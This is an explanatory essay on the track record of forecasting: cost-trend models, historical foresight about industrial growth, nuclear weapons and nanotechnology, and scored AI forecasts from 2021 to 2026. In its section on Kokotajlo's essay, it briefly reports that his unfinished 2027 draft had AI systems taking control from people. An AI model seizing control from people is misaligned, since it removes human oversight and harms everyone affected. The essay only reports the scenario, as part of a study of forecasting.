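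Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so researchers cannot check their calibration. When they did express confidence, they mostly used words such as "likely", which people take to mean very different probabilities.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. Anyone can get a perfect score by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To find out whether a forecaster has any skill, researchers need to know how a simpler method would have done on the same questions. The organisers of old forecasting exercises seldom asked a group of educated people the same questions or extended existing trends for comparison.

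Center for Inquiry (1997) describes a rare study of expert predictions that included a comparison group, made up of psychics. The experts were right 16 per cent of the time and the psychics 6 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. With partial hits included, the experts scored 35 per cent and the psychics 14 per cent, a statistically significant difference. So a score of 35 per cent can reflect real skill. But the psychics each made nearly twice as many predictions and may have picked less likely events. A better test would have had both groups answer the same questions.

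Asimov was one of the experts in that study, and none of his predictions came true. The experts made about seven predictions each on average. If Asimov made seven and had a one-in-six chance of being right on each, he would get them all wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a short list of predictions is a poor guide to anyone's ability. The results also depend on who scores the predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale, and it gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten that both had scored.

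The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts questions with fixed sets of answers, which let him compare their accuracy with random guessing. Their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, although the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected. Most questions in Tetlock's later tournaments closed within six months. On one measure, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed, while the best forecasters were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

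Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics and economics, such as which party would control a legislature two elections later. Such outcomes may be close to random, however much anyone knows. It could be much easier to forecast the cost of a product that has become cheaper every year for decades.

### Forecasting from a trend in cost

Cost trends avoid many of the problems that Muehlhauser found. The prices are already on record, extending a trend requires no judgement about wording, and researchers can repeat the forecast thousands of times on old data. The best-known trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a general version in which the cost of a technology tends to fall by a constant percentage each year.

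They worked with the natural logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If y is the log of cost, their basic model is:

y next year = y this year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative when costs are falling. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A shock has a permanent effect in this model. If a shortage raises a product's price by 10 per cent this year, the expected fall next year starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line.

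Suppose a forecaster has records of m yearly changes and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. She estimates the drift by averaging the m changes, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to today's y. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks:** τ further shocks will occur, each with a variance of K², so together they contribute τK².
- **The wrong drift:** an average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Her mistake about the drift grows in proportion to τ, so it contributes τ²K²/m.

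These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

New shocks add more to the expected squared error than error in the estimated drift does, unless the forecast extends further ahead than the records extend back. For a 20-year forecast, the bracket is 100 with five yearly changes on record and about 32 with thirty-three. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same records, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the error if m is 5 and adds 7 per cent if m is 33.

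Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, milk and beer. From each past year, they forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead, using only the five most recent changes up to that past year. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so they could pool results for a steady product like milk with those for a volatile one like computer memory.

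The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implied, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it implied. Farmer and Lafond explained this by supposing that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. They added one number to describe how strongly successive shocks are related, and set it to 0.63 to fit the errors. The model then matched the errors well, but this is not a completely independent test because the value was chosen to fit them. Still, the same value had to work for all 20 horizons.

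This study offers the best evidence here that people can predict a pattern without knowing its details. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how the products would become cheaper. Popper was right that they could not know which inventions would lower costs, but they could estimate how fast costs would fall and how wrong that estimate was likely to be.

### The price of solar panels in 2030

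Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes.

For 2030, τ is 17, so the log of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10, or 1.7. This multiplies the price by e^−1.7, or about 0.18, giving a central forecast of 15 cents per watt.

The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58, and a standard deviation of 0.76. Allowing for runs of shocks increases the standard deviation to about 1.03. The 95 per cent range is then 2 cents to $1.13, a factor of about 7.5 on either side of the central forecast.

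For the price to be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, its log would have to end up at least 1.7 above the forecast. That is 1.65 standard deviations, and the probability of ending up that far above the forecast is about 5 per cent. The simple formula, which ignores the runs, gives only about 1.3 per cent, so anyone relying on it would have been too sure that prices would fall.

A range as wide as 2 cents to $1.13 can still help answer some questions. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its price showed no trend. Solar panels would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years (ln(3)/0.10). An investor could use that estimate without knowing the price of either technology in any later year.

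### What the trend model leaves out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not clearly show that they were improving. They judged this from each technology's whole history, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. That forecaster might have wrongly expected one of the 13 to keep getting cheaper, and the results leave out such errors. The researchers contrast their method with expert forecasts, which for decades put the cost of nuclear power in the United States at about a third of what it turned out to be. But nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped, so their results do not show how a trend forecast would have done there.

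The data also treat a television from 1970 as the same product as a much better one from 1990, so falling costs understate progress in some industries. The model has no separate term for lasting changes in a trend. Several technologies in the data went through such changes, so the measured errors include their effects, but not the effects of a larger change than any of these. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

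Forecasts of a technology's cost don't necessarily improve when they include a cause of the decline. Wright's law relates cost to experience, so that each doubling of the total units ever made reduces the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law. Their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size, as we should expect when production grows at a steady rate, because experience then also grows steadily and the two laws give almost the same line. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either would still hold if production suddenly accelerated.

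More importantly, the model applies only to products that already exist and have a price. No one could have predicted electric light from the price records of gas lamps. We also can't use a cost forecast to predict what people will do with a cheap product, and Wise's forecasters and the three novelists found this kind of effect hardest to predict.

Even for an existing product, the forecast range eventually becomes very wide. For solar panels over 100 years, the simple formula gives a 95 per cent range from about 1/370 of the central forecast to about 370 times it, assuming the same trend lasts the whole century.

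Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Suppose we use 33 yearly changes to forecast two technologies 20 years ahead, one with a drift of −0.10 and the other with a drift of −0.50. The simple formula gives a 95 per cent range that extends by a factor of about 3 in each direction for the slower technology and about 85 for the faster one. But the central forecast is for the slower one to become about 7 times cheaper and the faster one about 22,000 times cheaper. Even at the pessimistic end of its range, the faster technology would become more than 250 times cheaper. We would know much less about its eventual price, but we could be more confident that the price would change a great deal, provided that whatever had driven the trend continued.

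## Steam, the atomic bomb and molecular manufacturing: what was seen in advance

A technology that does not exist yet has no price record to extend, so people who want to foresee its effects have to reason from something else. During the industrial revolution, economists tried to foresee how far growth could go. Physicists thought about nuclear war before anyone had tested a bomb, and Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule. In each case we can ask what pattern they foresaw, which details they got wrong, what anyone did because of the forecast, and whether that helped.

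### Economists who expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works between 1776 and 1817, while Britain was industrialising. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, all three failed to notice the transformation and dismissed the possibility that one could happen. An ordinary Briton in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through an industrial revolution at home.

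The economists had a good argument. Production needs labour, capital and land, and people can increase the first two but not the third. Nearly everything came from the land, including food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal that ironworkers used for smelting. A bigger iron industry needed more woodland, which left less farmland to feed the ironworkers. As the economy grew, farmers would have to use poorer soil or work the good soil harder, each extra worker would add less output, and growth would slow to a halt.

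Smith also had a precedent in Holland. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) treats interest rates as the main clue to his thinking. Smith took low rates as a sign that a country was running out of profitable investments. The English government could borrow at 3 per cent and the Dutch government at 2 per cent, so Holland seemed close to its limit, with England some way behind on the same path. Dutch growth had in fact stalled, and the share of Dutch people living in towns fell from about 34 per cent in 1700 to under 30 per cent in 1800.

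England escaped by burning coal. Plants capture only a few thousandths of the sunlight that reaches them. Wrigley reports that all the plant growth in the United Kingdom could supply at most as much energy each year as 40 million tons of coal. In 1913 British miners dug up 287 million tons, about seven times that limit. They were using up plant growth stored over millions of years, while earlier generations had relied on what grew each year.

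The economists' argument still holds as a conditional forecast, but they left out the condition that growth will eventually slow if an economy gets its energy and materials from the land. Popper's point about unmade discoveries only partly explains this mistake, because people already used coal to heat houses, boil salt and make bricks. It was harder to foresee that inventors would improve the steam engine until coal could replace horses as well as firewood.

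There was also little acceleration to notice. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output per head grew by 0.35 per cent a year between 1780 and 1801, a rate that would double it in about 200 years. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. It attributes much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land, the factor on which the economists of the time had based their argument.

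Growth might also have stopped. The economic historian Joel Mokyr can easily imagine Britain switching from wool to cotton and from animals to inefficient steam engines, and then advancing no further. Someone in 1800 who thought stagnation likely may therefore have judged the odds well, though it was a mistake to think it inevitable. Some historians of economics doubt that the three men made that mistake, because the three treated the end of growth as so distant that it may have been more an analytical device than a forecast.

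People did act on the theory. Ricardo used it to argue that Britain should let in cheap foreign grain. Parliament agreed in 1846, long after his death, and imported food later made up for the land Britain lacked. The policy worked for roughly the reason he gave, although he was wrong about where the economy was heading. Malthus claimed that poor relief encouraged people to have children they could not feed. His claim helped the supporters of the 1834 Poor Law, which drove many poor people into workhouses.

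The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay saw more than the economists did. In an 1830 essay, which Econlib reproduces, he imagined Britain in 1930 with fifty million people, all better fed, clothed and housed, and with machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered" in every house. He said he was prophesying nothing, and that many readers would think such a prophecy insane. By 1931 about 49 million people lived in Britain and Ireland, and they were far richer than their great-grandparents. Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the electric generator in 1831, and a century later about a third of British homes had electricity. Macaulay's specific predictions were less accurate, including that everyone would travel by steam and that farmers would cultivate the top of Ben Nevis, Britain's highest mountain.

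Macaulay based this picture on the past. He argued that the Parliament of 1720 would not have believed a true description of 1830, and that people in every age know things have improved but expect no further improvement. He considered Smith's example of Holland, and suspected that it had kept getting richer while other countries overtook it. But he could not explain why growth would continue, and the same reasoning would have misled him if Britain had stagnated as Mokyr imagines. The forecast also did not support his view that government should do little beyond keeping the peace, protecting property and spending carefully. Britain also grew after Parliament passed factory laws and paid for sewers.

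Other people had foreseen the machines without foreseeing the wealth. In 1673 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens suggested that a gunpowder engine might power vehicles on land, on water and perhaps in the air. He did not foresee the economy that Macaulay later described without specifying the devices.

### Physicists who described the nuclear age before the bomb

In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described a world war in the 1950s in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities, and the survivors set up a world government. His bombs go on exploding for weeks, unlike real ones. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of useful atomic power as "moonshine". Within a day or so Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave out two, each could strike another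 atom, and the process would multiply in a chain reaction.

Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and guessed early on that it might be beryllium. He still patented the idea in 1934, and later assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Other scientists discovered only in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, so Szilard had foreseen the form of a solution five years before anyone knew the material. In 1939 he worked with Albert Einstein on a letter that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. La radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* traces the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, back to that warning.

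In March 1940, when many physicists still thought a uranium bomb impossible, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham noticed that the usual arguments had overlooked the possibility of separating out uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the metal. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they worked out what such a bomb would mean. They concluded that no structure could withstand it, and that the wind would spread radioactive material, so an attacker could probably not use it without killing large numbers of civilians. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They therefore urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

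Their estimates were much less accurate than their conclusions. They thought a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, roughly 140 times as much. They expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, and the real one was about fifteen times as strong. They also thought Germany could separate the uranium in a plant too small to attract attention, but the American plants employed tens of thousands of people.

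Frisch and Peierls had said that the critical size was the only uncertain part of their reasoning, so they knew where they might be wrong, though not by how much. The mistake did not affect their claims about shelters and deterrence, which depended on how destructive a finished bomb would be. It did affect the decision to build one, because a project that needed a pound of material looked manageable in wartime, and the true figure might well have discouraged the British government.

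According to the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, all the histories of the period acknowledge the document's part in starting the British and American bomb projects. The MAUD Committee, which the British government set up to examine Frisch and Peierls's idea, concluded in July 1941 that the bomb would work and could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Germany had never been close to having a bomb, so the memorandum's stated purpose of deterring it had turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody in Britain could have known that in 1940. Frisch and Peierls had thought that civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but the United States used it on two Japanese cities.

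In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the group's chair, James Franck, tried to influence that choice. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts. It also argued that the country could not monopolize uranium, since a state as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find some. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

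The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. The race came, but the Soviet Union had started earlier, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The report also underestimated how far weapons would develop. It described a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, with somewhat larger ones to follow within ten years. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb 750 times as powerful as the one described. The report's surprise attack relied on bombs hidden in American cities beforehand, and it did not discuss long-range missiles that could deliver them.

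Franck and colleagues were less hopeful about deterrence than Frisch and Peierls had been. They thought having more bombs would not make the United States safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes the 1940 counter-threat as mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. But that requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack, and nuclear powers later spent enormous sums on submarines and buried missiles to get them. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years after 1945. Deterrence may be the reason, but we cannot tell from a single history how much of this was luck.

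The scientists did not know whether countries could agree on international control of nuclear weapons, but a surprise attack on Japan looked like a mistake either way. If countries could agree, an attack would destroy the trust they needed, so it would be better to show the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. If they could not, even a demonstration would start an arms race sooner than necessary.

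The government committee that considered a demonstration of the bomb rejected it. Talks on international control failed in 1946, and Americans did not scatter their cities and factories across the country, which the scientists had called the only other effective protection. The best forecast of the three cases therefore changed almost nothing at the time. Following its advice might not have prevented the arms race, given what Soviet spies had already learned. Franck and colleagues' proposal for exact bookkeeping of every pound of uranium mined did come into use in another form. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, now check governments' accounts of their nuclear material.

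### A manufacturing revolution that has not arrived

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would put molecules together under computer control. They could make almost anything that physics allows, including copies of themselves. He expected cheap goods and the repair of damaged cells, but also new weapons and the danger that self-copying machines would get out of control. In a reissue, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2023) writes that world competition is pushing people towards the "greatest technological breakthrough in history".

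His best evidence was that living cells are full of molecular machines, so such machines are possible. He also relied on what the laws of physics permit and on general ideas about how technology develops. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which he helped to found, says these were enough for confidence in the technology even with only a general idea of how to reach it.

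At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer when pressed, that large-scale applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. A 1993 prediction recorded by Elon University said that by around 2015 the equivalent of a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 matched perhaps a handful of them.

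The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, the record of a 2003 exchange between Smalley and Drexler, names his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler's fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers to control every atom in a reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

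Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, does. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build things to a set of instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that a rigid machine could build in diamond or metal. In 2006 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

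Smalley also feared that talk of dangerous nanotechnology would reduce public support for the field. The Foresight Institute attributes his objections to this fear, saying he wanted to protect government funding after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote an alarming article in 2000. The institute is not a neutral source, and Smalley's motives don't determine whether his chemical arguments were right.

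Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" came to cover almost anything very small. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* lists motor oil, sunscreen, ski wax and a $420 face cream. More serious work included tiny semiconductor structures for better lasers. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes work on capsules that carry drugs and release them on demand. Similar research later produced the particles that carry messenger RNA in the Covid vaccines.

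Those particles assemble themselves, as many structures in cells do. The physicist Richard Jones thinks this helps explain why Drexler's version has made so little progress. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he points out that at this scale heat constantly jostles everything, surfaces stick together, and water is so thick that moving parts stop as soon as nothing is pushing them. Cells use these conditions, whereas a miniature factory robot would have to work against them. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) had made a related criticism, that enthusiasts imagined handling atoms the way a model-maker handles parts.

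Some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment instead. Jones doubts this, because American disputes did not stop researchers in other countries, and if the technology were easy, someone in China would probably have built it by now. Some people think advanced AI will soon develop molecular manufacturing. Jones finds that plausible if politics was the obstacle, but less so if the design took the wrong lessons from biology. Drexler's predicted dates were wrong, but whether the technology is possible is still an open question.

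Early concern about the dangers of molecular manufacturing took up few resources. The Foresight Institute published safety guidelines for self-copying machines, but no such machines existed. Open Philanthropy (2014) was still looking into nanotechnology as a possible global catastrophe, and asked a scientist how plausible molecular manufacturing was and whether progress towards it could be tracked. A few interviews are a small effort for checking a serious danger. The damage to the field's reputation may have been more significant. In a 2017 study of how new fields grow, Muehlhauser discussed molecular nanotechnology under the heading of failure modes, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, uses it to warn readers against Silicon Valley's present promises.

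According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler's ideas also helped to launch the worldwide surge in nanotechnology funding, including a multi-billion-dollar American programme, though most of that money went to other kinds of research. There is no sign yet that the early warnings about safety protected anyone. That alone does not make them a mistake, just as fire insurance is not a mistake merely because the house has not burned down. But deciding whether insurance is worthwhile requires some idea of how likely a fire is, and nobody had a good way to estimate the chance that assemblers would be built.

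### Why remembered forecasts are a poor sample

The Franck Report, like Wells's *Anticipations*, may be famous partly because it came true. If 100 committees each made five predictions, every one with an even chance of being right, about three committees would get all five right by luck. A historian who read only those committees' reports would think them remarkable. Franck and his colleagues were doing much better than guessing, since they gave reasons we can check. But we do not know how many equally confident warnings from the same years turned out to be wrong.

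In 1937 British defence planners expected German bombers to kill 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. Many people had believed that there was no defence against bombers, as Frisch and Peierls later believed of the atomic bomb, but radar and fast fighters provided one. Frisch and Peierls had a better argument, because atomic bombers need far fewer successful flights. A defence that shoots down one bomber in ten on each raid will soon wear out an ordinary bombing force, but if 100 aircraft carry atomic bombs and the defenders stop 90 of them, the other ten can still destroy a city each.

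The forecast of molecular manufacturing has not come true, so including it makes the sample a little fairer, but it is also a famous case. To learn how often such foresight succeeds, researchers would have to collect every warning from some period, regardless of what happened afterwards, and score them all.

Three cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can know anything useful about a transformed world until the technology exists, because Franck and colleagues knew useful things about a world with nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. The cases also suggest that foresight is better when less of the work on a technology remains. By June 1945 American factories were already producing the material for the bombs, while in 1986 nobody could build an assembler or say what the first steps towards one should be. Three examples cannot confirm this, because they differ in many other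 ways, including how far ahead people were looking.

Accuracy did not determine influence either. Frisch and Peierls got the critical size wrong by a factor of more than a hundred but still helped persuade two governments to build the bomb. Franck and colleagues were right about most of what mattered, yet they failed to persuade their government. One likely reason is that both groups were addressing governments at war. Frisch and Peierls recommended a weapon in their 1940 memorandum, while Franck and colleagues asked in their 1945 report that an almost finished one not be used.

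## How forecasts about AI have fared

AI forecasts from the 2020s are easier to judge than most old predictions, because many give dates and numbers and several groups answered the same questions. We can also score the parts of a forecast separately, since a forecaster may be right about the direction of change and the order of events but wrong about the speed or about details such as the method. If structure is easier to foresee than detail, forecasts should score well on direction and order and badly on speed and details.

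### The dates that Good and Vinge gave

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists this forecast as falsified, which is a little harsh, since Good said only that such a machine was probable.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By December 2026, machines were far better than people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others, so superhuman intelligence had not arrived. Vinge's outer limit was still more than three years away.

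The archive also includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This took 39 years, almost four times as long as they predicted. We can't use such a list to work out how often AI forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out the forecasts that were correct and those that underestimated progress.

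### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published an unusually detailed forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

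| Part | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chatbots become popular and turn into assistants that carry out tasks | Right |
| Direction | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political territories | Mostly wrong |
| Order | Programs that predict text, then chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents | Right |
| Speed | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly by 2026 | Too low; more than a billion |
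| Speed | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| Speed | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | Too late; 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing a machine |
| Detail | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 | Close; one 2024 model took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Detail | Agents come from training language models on games | Wrong; companies used mathematics, coding and web research |

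*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored 35 of the forecast's claims about 2022 through 2024 and counted 19 as completely right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The scorer spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another reader might have marked some claims differently. For example, the evaluation lists the prediction that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier (2026) says that they did train some in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

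Forecasts of a general direction were not always more accurate than detailed ones. The forecast about propaganda was broad and structural, and it mostly failed, whereas a precise figure for computing power was nearly right. According to the evaluation, specific technical claims seemed to do better than claims about society. Wise's forecasters and the three science-fiction writers had the same weakness, so whether a prediction is about a machine or about people's use of it may matter more than how vague it is. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though its real effect might be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared, since bot farm operators do not publish their results.

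The order of technical steps is the best evidence here for structural prediction. Kokotajlo says he asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He got some of them wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises his essay highly, points out that he predicted the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

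Kokotajlo ended his essay before the part that would have tested ideas about a singularity. In a later note, he explained that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems took control from people, which he found difficult and confusing to write about. Readers who expected slow progress had apparently found the published years reasonable without noticing where they led. The essay is therefore good evidence that someone could foresee the approach to very capable AI, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can foresee what comes after it.

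### What the best forecasters expected in 2022

Kokotajlo was one person, and people remember his essay partly because it did well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer sample. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either experts or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025.

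Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
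| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If we treat the results as independent and multiply the probabilities, the outcomes favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress than people expected probably caused all four results, so the fair ratio is much closer to those for single questions, which range from about 2 to 4. Both groups were wrong mainly about speed. On the Olympiad question, they forecast the year in which AI would win gold, not whether it ever would.

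The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured about 0.01 million. So the participants weren't too cautious in general, and making every forecast more dramatic would have made some of them worse.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits such rules. Participants' accuracy was also almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so a good score on three-year questions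 is not yet a reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts.

### "AI 2027" and its authors' marks

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, used the same year-by-year method to describe a possible path to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were somewhat later. Some readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction.

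Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 and 2029 a 15 per cent chance each, and spreads the remaining half over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it is wrong, in which case progress will be slower than forecast. The authors should therefore have expected events to happen later than in their story.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July, when they had more data.

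Individual results varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that a leading system would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The graders averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75 per cent instead of 65.

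Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that personal assistants would struggle to find users. One error was that the story gave one company a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, while the AI Futures Project, which produced the story, put the actual lead at no more than two months. This could matter more than a few points on a test, since a company with a long lead has time to slow down for safety, but one whose rivals are weeks behind may feel that it doesn't.

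Counting from April 2025, the scenario's explosive phase begins after 21 months, in January 2027, and ends after 33, in January 2028. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that events follow the same path at a constant fraction of the speed, which is doubtful if the scenario's main claim is that progress will speed up.

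### Eighteen months of underestimates

The economy and the tests moved faster again in 2026. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

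| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Authors of "AI 2027" | The largest AI company has yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
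| AI researchers | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | By October 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd had been more optimistic than most about both. He expected AI to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, so he was roughly right about how high the scores would go, but his timing was off by more than three years.

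He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Extending such a score in a straight line therefore gives a forecast that is far too low.

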